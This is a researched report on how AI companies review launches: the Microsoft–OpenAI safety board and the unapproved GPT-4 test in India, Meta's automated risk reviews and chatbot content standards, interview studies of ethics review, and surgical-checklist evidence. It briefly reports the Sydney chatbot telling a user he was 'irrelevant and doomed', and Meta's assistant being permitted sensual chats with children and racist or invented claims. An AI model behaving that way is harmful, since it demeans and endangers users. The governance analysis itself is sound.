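Microsoft and OpenAI had a stronger launch review, at least on paper. Their joint Deployment Safety Board reviewed OpenAI's most capable models before release, according to a paper Microsoft prepared for the UK's AI Safety Summit (Microsoft, 2023). The companies set up the process in 2021, before any law or outside commitment required one. A model that crossed an agreed capability threshold needed a review before its first release or its use in a product. Staff documented in detail how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks, and included the results of adversarial tests. Microsoft then ran its own safety review of the model inside each product.

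In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's approval. The New Yorker described the episode in April 2026, drawing on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. OpenAI had advised against the test, and the users did not know they were trying GPT-4, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4 and later confirmed it.

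OpenAI's directors learned of the test in India by accident, when an employee took one of them, Tasha McCauley, aside as she was leaving a meeting and asked if she knew about "the breach" there. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it, according to a passage of the New Yorker article that the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*. The test was one of the red flags that led the directors to briefly fire Altman in 2023, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*.

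The test's effect on users is less clear. On 23 November 2022, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot named Sydney had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the exchange was real, but Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor to the new Bing. Microsoft also told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020 using "earlier models", so the user may not have been talking to GPT-4. If the complaint was genuine, Microsoft had a public warning almost three months before Sydney's strange replies made headlines worldwide.

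A joint board can hold a model back only if both companies wait for its decision. Microsoft had a working copy of the model, and OpenAI's advice evidently didn't stop Microsoft from using it. The board would have had control over the release if the software that runs the model had blocked outside users until an approval was recorded.

The India test also shows how a leak can correct the impression left by a published account. In its 2023 description of the board, Microsoft named GPT-4 as one of the models that had gone through the process. Few readers would have guessed from this that people in India had used the model before the board approved it, though both can be true.

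The directors also had trouble finding out what the board had approved. In winter 2022 Altman told them the board had cleared three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, another director, later learned it had cleared only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described a similar problem in sworn testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. She said Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Sworn testimony deserves more weight than an anonymous quote because lying under oath is a crime. But Murati wasn't a neutral witness, because she had supplied material for the memos that helped persuade the directors to fire Altman. A register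 of the safety board's decisions, open to directors and senior staff, would have let her and Toner check such claims.

At the trial in May 2026, Musk's lawyers alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. Their expert on nonprofit governance, David Schizer, said that directors could not accept such conduct even if the model proved safe, Piedmont Exedra reported. Schizer assumed the allegation was true, so his testimony isn't evidence for it. His principle is still a good one for launch reviews, because if a launch skips its review and goes well, the next team with a deadline will want to skip theirs too.

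Companies can also weaken a launch requirement by allowing too little time for testing. According to Storyboard18, the *Financial Times* reported in April 2025, citing eight sources, that OpenAI had recently given its testers only a few days to check new models, much less time than before.

An OpenAI representative's account in the Sun Journal describes how the company prepared for a tight testing schedule before it launched GPT-4o in 2024. The representative agreed with company leaders, including Murati, that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would release an earlier version that the testing team had already checked. The team also rehearsed the tests so that it could start as soon as the model was ready. A fallback like this makes it easier for a reviewer to reject a model, because the company still has something to launch that day. It can't make up for the short testing period,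 because a fault that takes three weeks to find won't show up in a few days of tests.

### Meta's automated risk review

Meta has changed the review process itself, which affects many more launches than one skipped or hurried test. For years, its product teams could not send an update to billions of users until human reviewers had approved it. The reviewers asked whether it might violate people's privacy, harm minors or help misleading and toxic content spread. In May 2025, Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, reported for NPR that the company planned to automate up to 90% of these risk assessments. They had obtained internal documents that described the new process:

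1. The product team fills in a questionnaire about its project.
2. In most cases an AI system returns an "instant decision", which lists the areas of risk and the requirements for dealing with them.
3. The team itself verifies that it has met those requirements, and then launches.

People still review some projects, for instance when a project involves new risks or the team wants more feedback. But human review is no longer the default, and the product team decides whether to ask for it. Decisions about products and data in the European Union stay with Meta's European headquarters in Ireland, so EU users may notice less of a change.

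Microsoft also uses a questionnaire and software to assign requirements, so that part of Meta's plan is fairly ordinary. The riskier part is letting the team confirm its own compliance without requiring anyone else to check.

### The argument about incentives

Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company doesn't judge them mainly on privacy. Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Krieger said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks".

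A team can answer the questionnaire truthfully and still get an incomplete list of requirements. Suppose a team adds a feature that suggests new contacts, and the questionnaire asks whether it is aimed at children. The team answers no, although many teenagers will use it, so the AI system leaves out the requirements for minors. The team meets every requirement on its list and sees no reason to ask for a human reviewer. A reviewer might have asked whether an adult stranger could use the feature to find teenagers, but the AI system has only the team's description. Because the same people answer the questions, check the work and decide whether to seek help, nobody is well placed to notice the mistake.

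A current Meta employee close to the reviews made a similar point: "We provide the human perspective of how things can go wrong." A former employee called the faster process almost "self-defeating", because outsiders closely examine every new Meta product and regularly find problems the company should have taken more seriously.

Some critics see a place for automation. Krieger saw room to streamline the reviews, but thought their quality would suffer if Meta streamlined them too much. He had left before the new system existed, so he could speak about the incentives but not about how well the software works. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, said that companies that want both speed and quality will need more AI, with human checks on it.

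### Meta's defence and the later staff cuts

Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people still handled "novel and complex issues", and that it audited automated decisions on projects no human had assessed. Its internal documents, however, showed that it was considering automated reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Both could be true, since some decisions in sensitive areas are low-risk, such as changing the colour of a button in the parental controls. But a person or an automated system first has to recognise that a decision is low-risk, which can be the hardest part of the review.

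In June 2025 Rob Sherman, who leads Meta's AI and privacy policy, wrote that the tool only flagged the legal and policy requirements for a product and did not make decisions about risk, according to CPO Magazine's *Meta Announces New Layoff of Privacy Compliance Employees*. This distinction matters less when no person sees the result, because if the tool misses a requirement and the team launches, the risk has in practice been accepted without anyone reviewing it.

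Meta gave its fullest defence in March 2026, in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, an article by Michel Protti, its chief compliance and privacy officer for products. Protti wrote that the company conducts "tens of thousands" of risk and compliance reviews a year. Experts used to spend hours gathering information and filling in forms before a review could start. AI now fills in much of this paperwork and compares new products with a library of policies and regulations. It also scans proposals and code during development. This early scanning may be the best argument for the system, because a problem is much easier to fix before the feature is finished than when a human reviewer finds it a week before launch, which may be too late.

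In most cases, Protti wrote, AI does "a first pass" while experts are "double checking for accuracy". This sounds safer than the process in the leaked documents, and Meta may have added checks after the criticism. But Protti also wrote that manual work should be the fallback, not the default. It is unclear whether an expert checks every result before launch or only a sample afterwards. Protti gave no error rate for the software or for the human reviewers it replaced, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviews have become better or only faster.

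Meta had also reduced the number of people who could do the checking. *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) reported that the company cut jobs in its risk organisation on 23 October 2025. Protti told staff that the company did not need "as many roles in some areas as we once did", and a spokesperson confirmed the cuts, according to Briefly's *Meta told some employees their jobs are being replaced by tech*. Meta did not disclose how many people were affected, but insiders put the number at more than 100, most of whom reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). In CPO Magazine's account of the same reporting, the figure includes people who moved to other jobs.

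In his memo, Protti said the automated process had produced "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes". If so, Meta may need fewer reviewers for routine cases. But it would also need experienced people to audit the software, and they learn to recognise unusual cases partly by working through ordinary ones.

In spring 2026 Meta cut about 8,000 more jobs, a tenth of its workforce, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026). It is unclear how many of those jobs were in risk. *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta then considered cutting some teams by up to 60%, but cancelled a second wave of layoffs when its AI agents did less than it had hoped. The reversal is a good reason to want error rates before accepting Meta's claim that its risk-review software can replace experienced staff, though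 it doesn't prove that the software performs badly, since the software does a different job from the agents.

### How much an audit can catch

Meta's main answer to the worry about errors is its audits. This example shows what an audit could find, using invented rates and a total at the low end of Protti's "tens of thousands".

| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Reviews in a year | 20,000 |
| Automated reviews (90%) | 18,000 |
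| Risky launches that the system wrongly treats as low-risk (1% of automated reviews) | 180 |
| Automated reviews in a random 5% audit | 900 |
| Wrongly classified launches that the audit should include, on average | 9 |
| Wrongly classified launches outside the audit | 171 |

An error rate of 1% would let through 180 risky launches a year, or about one every two days. The audit would include about nine of them, which may already have reached users unless Meta audits before launch.

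The audit is much better at showing that a problem exists, because the chance that it would include none of the 180 risky launches is about 0.95¹⁸⁰, or one in 10,000. It would also give Meta a rough estimate of the total. If auditors found nine errors in 900 reviews, the 95% confidence interval for the whole year would be about 80 to 340 risky launches.

This assumes that auditors recognise every error they see. If they read only the team's questionnaire, an answer that misled the software may mislead them too, so they would need to try the feature or question the team. They would also need to check whether the team had met its requirements, since the 180 errors include only launches that the software put in the wrong category.

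Meta could catch more errors with the same number of checks by directing some of them at launches more likely to contain errors. Suppose 1,800 of the automated launches involve private messages or teenage users, and these contain 108 of the 180 errors. If auditors spend half of their 900 checks on this group, they should find 27 errors there. The other 450 checks, spread at random over the remaining 16,200 launches, should find two more. The total would be 29 errors, compared with nine if all 900 checks were random, and the remaining random checks would still give some warning of errors in unexpected places.

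Human reviewers make mistakes too. If they had wrongly passed 2% of the same 18,000 launches, they would have let 360 risky ones through, and the software would have halved that number. Software also tends to repeat its mistakes, which is dangerous at first but can make them easier to trace and fix than a tired reviewer's. If all nine errors in the audit involved features that suggest new contacts, Meta could search for every similar launch and correct the rule.

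### When the common rule is wrong

Protti also promised that automation would apply safety standards more consistently. That helps only when the standards are good, and another leak from Meta shows a case where they weren't. In August 2025 Reuters described "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal document of more than 200 pages that staff and contractors used to decide which chatbot answers were acceptable when they built and trained Meta's AI products.

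Meta's standards allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, according to *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows* (2025), a Reuters story carried by Global News. They also let Meta's assistant write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. The assistant could also invent a story that a living member of the British royal family had a sexually transmitted infection, as long as it added that the story was untrue.

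According to the document, Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved these rules. The rules were concrete, with sample answers and pictures, so people could easily follow them whether or not they were good.

Suppose a grader checks 1,000 chatbot replies to children against a standard that permits flirtation, and 40 of them are flirtatious. A grader who follows the standard would pass all 40, as would a second grader or an AI system trained to apply the same rules. Meta would then have a failure rate of zero and perfect agreement between its graders, which usually suggest a good test, even though a grader who ignored the standard and objected to the replies would have protected children better.

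Meta confirmed that the document was authentic, which makes this leak much stronger evidence than an anonymous complaint. A spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages about children "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said Meta had removed them. He also admitted that the company had enforced its ban on such conversations inconsistently. Meta therefore seems to have had a general policy that prohibited these conversations and a detailed standard that allowed them, and a contractor grading hundreds of replies a day would probably follow the detailed standard.

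A common standard needs its own review because one bad line can affect every product that uses it. Child-safety specialists who did not write the rules could read the sample answers before anyone applies them. Contractors, who see more of the actual conversations than executives do, could have a way to challenge a rule and get an answer. Meta removed the passages about children only after Reuters sent it questions, and Senator Edward Markey cited the delay as evidence that the company had no regard for child safety.

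Meta later added new rules for teenagers' use of its chatbots, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*. But when Reuters published its story, Meta had not revised other passages its reporters had flagged, and it declined to provide the updated document.

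## What interviews and surveys of practitioners found

Researchers' interviews are better evidence about ordinary launches than journalists' reports, because researchers can ask a wider range of staff similar questions, while journalists tend to hear from employees who lost an argument. The main academic studies appeared between 2020 and 2024, before Microsoft rewrote its Standard and before agents made up much of its review work, so they are best read as accounts of past practice. The newest evidence comes from a technology news site's surveys, which have larger problems.

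### Adding ethics review to the release process

Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. They were engineers, product managers and researchers in the United States whose work included measuring harms, red teaming and advising product teams. Eighteen of them worked at companies with 80,000 to 300,000 employees. The interviews took place between February and July 2023 and lasted 30 to 60 minutes each.

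At some companies, ethics review began as an optional service. One participant remembered "banging on virtual doors" to persuade product teams to take part. The reviews became mandatory later, once senior leaders supported them. By then the reviewers had a workable procedure and product teams knew what to expect. But while reviews are optional, the teams that most need one can decline it.

The companies with more developed programmes put ethics review alongside the privacy, security and accessibility reviews that every team already had to pass. Legal and policy staff flagged high-risk products, which went through several checkpoints with named approvers. Before each release to a new audience, the product team had to submit documents such as a risk assessment and test results. Participants said senior leaders read the documents closely and sometimes asked whether a team had picked flattering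 data. Reviewers required essential changes before the release and scheduled changes that would take longer for later releases.

Where no such process existed, ethics staff had to find out about launches through personal contacts. Even a product manager whose team tried to track other teams' schedules said some release dates stayed secret.

### The launches reviewers could change

Ethics staff had the most influence when they could cite a law. One participant said that a single lawyer who called something a legal requirement could override "any amount of executive disgruntlement". Ethics staff were also effective when a fault made the product worse for its users, such as a language model making up facts. A public scandal gave them unusual power for a while, and some used it to start longer projects.

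They had much less success when a fix would remove a selling point. An applied scientist described a generative AI product whose ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive requests because people might misuse the answers. The product team wanted to sell that function, so it kept it and accepted stricter limits elsewhere as a compromise. The same scientist had joined another team's major launch three months before the release date and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

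Problems that affected few people were also hard to get fixed. An engineer wanted to promote better local civic content, but the product team objected that this "little sliver of content" would not help the team reach its main targets. A product manager who worked on fairness said there was "virtually no way" to get a fix made if it would hurt the product and the company faced no legal risk.

Adding a measurement was easier than changing a product. One company built a fairness metric into its A/B testing system, which gives different users different versions of a product and compares the results. Engineers could then see the fairness result, but a participant said that getting them to act on it was harder. Ahlawat and colleagues suggest counting how often an update is approved despite crossing the threshold for bias. A company could collect this figure easily, and it would be much better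 evidence of enforcement than the number of reviews.

The study cannot show what share of launches the reviews changed. The researchers interviewed ethics staff, not the product managers they disagreed with, and many participants said they saw little of the final decision. The product managers may sometimes have been right. Even the scientist who received that blunt instruction thought product managers should have the last word, because they also have to consider cost and whether the product is useful.

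### Approval again after every model change

*Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Nahar, Kästner and colleagues, 2024) studied teams at Microsoft that were building large language models into products. Every team needed approval from the Deployment Safety Board before releasing a feature that used one. The board mainly confirmed that teams had completed the standard responsible AI checks. Microsoft had set up a board of that name with OpenAI to review the most capable models, so by 2024 the name covered much more routine work.

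The researchers, four of whom worked at Microsoft, interviewed 26 managers, engineers, data scientists and researchers. They then emailed a survey to 12,878 employees who had contributed to repositories containing language-model code. Of the 332 people who replied, 182 answered the part about language models.

When a team changed its model, it had to rerun its tests on stored examples, repeat the red teaming and get the board's approval again before it could compare the old and new models in tests with real users. One manager said that any change to the prompts, the written instructions that steer a model, also meant going through "everything again". Nahar and colleagues describe the rule as applying to significant changes, so teams may have disagreed about which changes counted.

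Small adjustments after switching models can substantially change a feature's answers, and about 40% of survey respondents reported problems with such switches. For example, an email assistant that politely declined meetings under the old model might accept them under the new one.

Teams may have carried out the checks unevenly. Only 56% of survey respondents reported using safety evaluations, 48% red teaming and 40% tests for bias and fairness. Specialists may have done this work for the other respondents, or some features may have been too early in development to need it. Approval may also have required less than its description suggests. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, particularly with a response rate below 3%.

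### The cost of frequent replacements

In a hypothetical case, a team needs one week to repeat its evaluation, one for red teaming, one for approval and two for the comparison with real users, or five weeks in total. If the supplier replaces the model every four months, the team spends 15 weeks a year checking replacements. If the supplier replaces it every two months, the team spends 30 weeks, more than half the year.

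Reviewers face the same problem on a larger scale. If 200 features use one model and the model changes three times a year, reviewers receive 600 requests for approval, almost a quarter of the roughly 2,500 generative AI cases Microsoft handled in the year to June 2026.

A team facing this burden might keep an outdated model to avoid the paperwork, or describe a replacement as a minor update. Automation is a better response, and some Microsoft teams had started on it. One had moved its red-team tests into the same software as its ordinary evaluations, and another was working towards weekly responsible AI tests. But only 30% of respondents ran their evaluations on a schedule, and 77% reported manual effort.

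In the invented example, if automation cut the evaluation and the red teaming to a day each, the process would take 17 working days instead of 25. Approval and the comparison with users would take nearly all the remaining time. A company could shorten the approval by having a central team test the new model once for the risks that all its features share. Each product team would then recheck only what depends on its own product, such as whether the email assistant still picks the right recipient.

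Automated tests can also be wrong. About half of the respondents had used language models to grade other models' answers, and some interviewees called these graders "flaky" because they judged similar answers differently. Many teams used them for a first pass and had people check the results. A company that skips the human check to save time might approve a worse model.

### Review boards with and without power

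Some organisations give the decision to a committee. In *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) interviewed 17 people about boards that review algorithms, including AI. They contacted 35 people and chose technical staff over executives. The interviews ran from July to September 2023 and covered technology, finance, health, government and other fields.

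Eight participants had a review board at their organisation, but only one of them worked in the technology sector. That board relied on volunteers, who read a product's documentation during the release process but could not stop the release. The two finance boards were much stronger. Their members served as part of their jobs, reviewed every model, gave riskier ones more scrutiny, and had to approve each model before it could go ahead.

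A board with real power can still approve some models quickly. One finance participant said that low-risk models could get approval almost instantly, while complex ones took two weeks to a month. Reviews could take far longer in health, where one participant described a process of more than a year for tools used with electronic health records, with several checkpoints of three to seven weeks each. A technology company could offer a fast route for simple features like the one in finance, much as Google's launch engineers did years earlier.

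One interview is not enough to conclude that boards at technology companies are usually powerless. Google's current forum for model launches, for instance, approves releases. Hadley and colleagues also warn that technical staff may not know about reviews elsewhere in a large organisation.

Hadley and colleagues rank boards among the more effective approaches, but this ranking rests on participants' opinions and does not establish that strong boards make AI safer. Nearly all the participants struggled to define success. Some boards counted reviews or approvals, and one finance participant pointed to the absence of public failures. A health board had a better measure, the number of problems it caught before deployment, but that number can fall because products improve or because reviewers stop looking hard.

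### Box-ticking and lone advocates

Michael Madaio, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, Luke Stark and Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research developed a fairness checklist with practitioners in 2020. They thought many published AI principles were too abstract to apply, according to a summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*. They also recognised that a checklist can get a team to look for a problem without settling what to do about it. In interviews, they asked practitioners how they dealt with unfairness, what they wanted or feared from a checklist, and how one might work in their organisations. The researchers and practitioners then revised the checklist together over several rounds.

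Madaio and his colleagues accepted that a procedure alone cannot resolve conflicts between values. For example, a checklist can require a team to measure whether a speech recogniser works worse for some accents, but people at the company still have to decide whether to delay a profitable launch for two months to fix the difference. If the checklist requires only the measurement, the team can complete the checklist and release the product unchanged.

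Designing a checklist with the people who will use it should make the questions clearer and more practical. It is weaker evidence that teams who weren't involved will use the checklist well, because people who helped write it have more reason to take it seriously. It also doesn't show whether the resulting products treat people more fairly.

Later interviews support the worry about box-ticking. Four of the 17 people Hadley and colleagues interviewed said that companies could use AI governance as marketing or performance, and three said that training was often superficial. In the study by Ahlawat and colleagues, one company hurriedly added a list of blocked words before public demonstrations of new products, and the list broke other systems there. Someone could still have recorded the original problem as solved because the company had added a safeguard.

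The interviews also show the weakness of relying on lone advocates. Many ethics staff could work only with product teams where someone happened to care about fairness and had time to help. Some spent so long building these relationships that they had less time to measure and fix problems. After one company laid off a senior ethics employee, it informally asked a colleague to continue some of the work as a volunteer. One of Hadley's participants thought a single data scientist could never make such a system work across a whole organisation.

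### Features that passed their tests and failed

*The agent evaluation gap* (2026), a survey of 157 organisations by the trade publication VentureBeat, reported that half had released an AI agent or language-model feature that passed internal evaluations and then caused a customer-facing failure within the past year. A quarter had seen this happen more than once. Only 5% fully trusted automated evaluation, and the most common complaint was that test results matched real-world outcomes poorly.

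Later rounds gave quite different figures. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reported 61% for August. *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows* (Kota, 2026) reported 42% for October, but that figure included failures that never reached customers.

| Survey round in 2026 | Who the percentage covers | What they reported | Share |
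|---|---|---|---|
| June | 157 organisations | A customer-facing failure after a pass | 50% |
| August | Those among 140 respondents whose organisations test before deployment | A customer-facing failure after a pass | 61% |
| October | Respondents who test before release | A failure that slipped past testing, with about half reaching customers | 42% |

If "about half" refers to the organisations, only about 21% had a customer-facing failure in the October round. A real fall from 61% to 21% in two months is very unlikely, because a question about the past year covers mostly the same months in both rounds. The difference probably comes from who answered or how VentureBeat worded the question. Kota also writes that the surveys "repeatedly" find between 42% and 52%, which excludes August's 61%.

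The survey's main weakness is its sample of self-selected VentureBeat readers and panel members, which changed each round. Between July and August, the share using OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59%. Companies seldom change their tools that fast, so the two groups were probably quite different. Even a random sample of 140 people would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

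The percentages also measure the share of companies that had at least one customer-facing failure, not the share of features that failed. A company that released 500 features and had one such failure counts the same as a company whose only feature failed. Almost any company that launches thousands of features a year would have to answer yes, however good its tests were.

The surveys still support the modest conclusion that systems that pass internal tests often have trouble after launch. In the Microsoft interviews, ten of the 26 participants likewise described faults that reached users or gaps in testing that could let them through. Kota goes further and argues that a system can pass a privacy checklist and still break its own privacy rules. That is plausible, but the published survey results concern AI failures in general. Kota proposes recording which versions each privacy test covers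 and which changes require a rerun, which is a good remedy for teams that change models often.

Companies' plans to let AI agents change live systems without human approval are also hard to track through these surveys. Plumb reports that the share allowing this, or building towards it, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. These figures exclude organisations without autonomous agents. Among all 140 August respondents, the share was 47%. The August survey included more people with the final say on AI purchases, but this does not explain the whole fall, because the share also fell among them. Respondents may have become more cautious, but both groups were self-selected, so the surveys are weak evidence that companies in general did.

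### What makes a requirement stick

The academic studies agree most clearly that a requirement should have a fixed place in the release process. Ten of Hadley's 17 participants said that AI governance worked better as part of an organisation's existing reviews, more than named any other factor. At Microsoft, approval was mandatory, so a team could not avoid the board by not contacting it. But a fixed place is not enough, since the scientist who had three months still had no say in the outcome.

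Executive backing gives reviewers a better chance of changing the product. Six of Hadley's participants named it as a condition for success. Ahlawat's participants described executives who supported ethics fixes against the wishes of product leaders and provided money and staff for new test data. This support can disappear when an executive leaves or the company cuts costs. Several of Ahlawat's participants lost their jobs before or after their interviews.

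Product teams also need expert help to meet requirements properly. A data scientist at Microsoft described engineers who expected a language model to pass every test, as ordinary software should, even though some failures were useful evidence of its limits. Another employee counted the model's own training as one of three safeguards, but Nahar and colleagues considered only the filters outside the model a real safeguard. About a third of survey respondents had involved data scientists in writing tests, and nearly all of them found it useful.

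Thirteen of the 17 participants in Hadley's study described tension between responsible AI and profit, and seven said people saw governance as a burden because it slowed development. Product teams in Ahlawat's study had goals of two weeks to three months, so they repeatedly put off fixes that took longer. Some ethics teams had responded by setting shared performance targets with product teams.

These studies cannot show how much each factor matters, because none of them compared launches with and without it. Many participants were also reviewers, who stand to gain from more authority and larger budgets. But their point about incentives does not depend on trusting them. If a product manager's bonus depends on launching by June, fixing a serious problem found in a May review could mean losing the bonus. Shared targets would at least give the manager something to gain by fixing the problem.

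## What experiments show about checklists and safety tests

A company could test its launch checklist by requiring it of some product teams but not others and comparing how often their features cause harm. Neither the interview studies nor the companies' published rules include such a trial. A surgical checklist is similar, because it is also a short, standard list that busy experts must complete before doing something risky. Hospitals have studied surgical checklists in hundreds of thousands of operations, and the studies disagree about how well they work.

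### Three studies of the surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist has 19 items. The surgical team goes through them aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. For example, staff confirm the patient's identity, introduce themselves by name and role, and count the sponges and needles.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients at eight hospitals around the world before and after the checklist was introduced. Death rates fell by almost half, and complications by more than a third. Many health systems then adopted the checklist, including Ontario's, where the government required hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues,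 2014) compared outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before adoption and the three months after, and found no significant change in deaths or complications.

Neither study had a control group. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reported a randomised trial at two Norwegian hospitals. Five surgical specialties adopted the checklist one after another, three to four weeks apart, in random order. Because some specialties had the checklist while others were still waiting for it, this "stepped-wedge" design helps to separate the checklist's effect from other changes over time.

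| Study | Patients or operations before and after | Deaths | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals worldwide | 3,733 and 3,955 | 1.5% to 0.8% | 11.0% to 7.0% |
| Ontario | 109,341 and 106,370 | 0.71% to 0.65% (not significant) | 3.86% to 3.82% (not significant) |
| Norway | 2,212 and 2,263 with full use of the checklist | 1.6% to 1.0% (not significant) | 19.9% to 11.5% |

The checklist may still have prevented some deaths in Ontario. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of death runs from a 20% fall to a 3% rise. If the small fall in the table was real, about 64 fewer patients died in those three months. But the study was large enough to rule out a fall close to the halving of deaths at the eight hospitals.

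The Norwegian trial is better evidence that the checklist itself reduced complications, though randomising the order in which only five specialties started using it isn't enough to make the groups alike. Orthopaedic operations made up 33% of the group without the checklist and 55% of the group with it. Complications still fell after Haugen and colleagues adjusted for this difference. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, criticises the trial for excluding operations in which staff hadn't fully used the checklist. The complication rate was still only 12.4% with those operations included, so the objection matters less than it seems.

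The same review describes a trial in India that randomly assigned 700 patients to surgery with or without the checklist. Deaths and bleeding fell, but the overall complication rate did not change, and the surgical teams knew which group each patient was in. All three meta-analyses assessed in *Safety of surgery* (González Mariño, 2024) linked the checklist to fewer deaths and complications, but confidence in them was rated "critically low" because of their methods. The checklist probably helps, but it is uncertain by how much.

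### Why the results disagree

Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but such records can be badly wrong. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) used video to study 45 operations in one Copenhagen operating room. Staff had completed 89% of the items according to the patients' records, but 47% according to the video. The researchers counted an item only if someone said it aloud at the right time, so staff may have checked others silently. Even so, the records showed the final round of checks in 93% of operations, while the video showed it in 80%.

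Staff may skip checklist steps in an emergency, when the patient is already in more danger, so comparing complete and incomplete checklists can overstate the checklist's effect. This could explain some of the gap in the Norwegian trial, where the published figures imply a complication rate of about 15% when staff did not fully use the checklist, compared with 11.5% when they did. Urbach and colleagues make a similar point about a Dutch hospital where deaths fell only among patients whose checklists were complete. The same bias would affect a comparison of careful and careless product teams, since a careful team would probably have fewer incidents with or without a checklist.

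Training is another possible explanation. Atul Gawande, a surgeon who helped develop the checklist, blames Ontario's result on a weak programme with no team training (*When checklists work and when they don’t*). He contrasts it with a programme at US veterans' hospitals that included a day of team training and cut deaths by 18% relative to other hospitals. Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher and former surgeon, argues in PSNet's *In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD* (2015) that the checklist's real purpose is to make everyone in the room feel responsible for safety, and that a government can't achieve this by ordering people to tick boxes.

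Gawande overstates the contrast a little. Ontario did not require formal team training, but 97 of the 101 hospitals reported using a special intervention or educational programme. Scotland's longer national effort fits this explanation better. According to *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, Scottish surgical deaths fell by a relative 36.6%, with no similar improvement among other patients. However, the checklist was part of a wider safety programme, so we can't attribute the whole fall to it.

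Ontario's death rate before the checklist was already below the eight hospitals' rate afterwards, so Ontario may have had less room to improve. But the mix of patients weakens this explanation. About 61% of the Ontario patients had day surgery, and a fifth had eye operations, which are rarely fatal. Among Ontario patients who stayed in hospital, the death rate before the checklist was 1.71%, slightly above the eight hospitals' starting rate.

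The design of the 2009 study probably explains part of its large effect. Staff knew that researchers were measuring their results, and people often work more carefully when they are observed. At one hospital, staff completed all six tracked safety steps for 94% of patients both before and after adopting the checklist, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better teamwork could explain the drop, but so could something unrelated to the checklist.

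The evidence from another hospital is more convincing. The share of patients there who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. The checklist prompted a step that doctors already knew would prevent infections.

### What carries over to software

Similarly, a launch requirement is more likely to work if it leads to a specific protection, such as software that holds every email until the user approves it. The Copenhagen videos also give reason not to rely on completion rates. An auditor could rerun a sample of the tests that product teams have recorded and compare the results.

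Software has an advantage here because a release system can automatically check that a test ran on the right version and block the launch if it didn't, though it can't check whether anyone thought seriously about how people might misuse the feature.

The size of the surgical effect does not carry over to AI launches. AI features differ from each other more than operations of one kind do. Hospitals can count deaths within 30 days, but users may not notice a privacy leak for months, if ever. Everyone in an operating room wants the patient to survive, whereas a product manager's targets may reward a quick launch. The pause before an incision typically took less than a minute in Copenhagen, while a launch review can take weeks.

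That burden is a reason to test requirements before adding more. In a BMJ debate with Haynes and Gawande, sceptics warned that healthcare staff were growing tired of safety measures, many of which lacked good evidence. A technology company could use the Norwegian design, introducing a new requirement to its product divisions in random order. Every division would eventually adopt it, and the company would learn whether it reduced incidents.

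Such a trial would be practical only for fairly common problems. If incidents follow 10% of launches and a checklist cuts this to 7%, the company would need about 1,350 launches in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Microsoft handles nearly enough generative AI cases in a year to fill both groups. If incidents follow only 1% of launches and the checklist cuts this to 0.7%, the trial would need about 14,700 launches in each group, or almost twelve years of Microsoft's cases. Launches from the same division tend to resemble each other, so the trial would need more launches than this in either case.

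### Two attack success rates that cannot be compared

Even a properly completed checklist can mislead if reviewers misinterpret its test results. Red teams often report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a system fulfills. *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a Microsoft paper by Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), shows how easily people misread this number.

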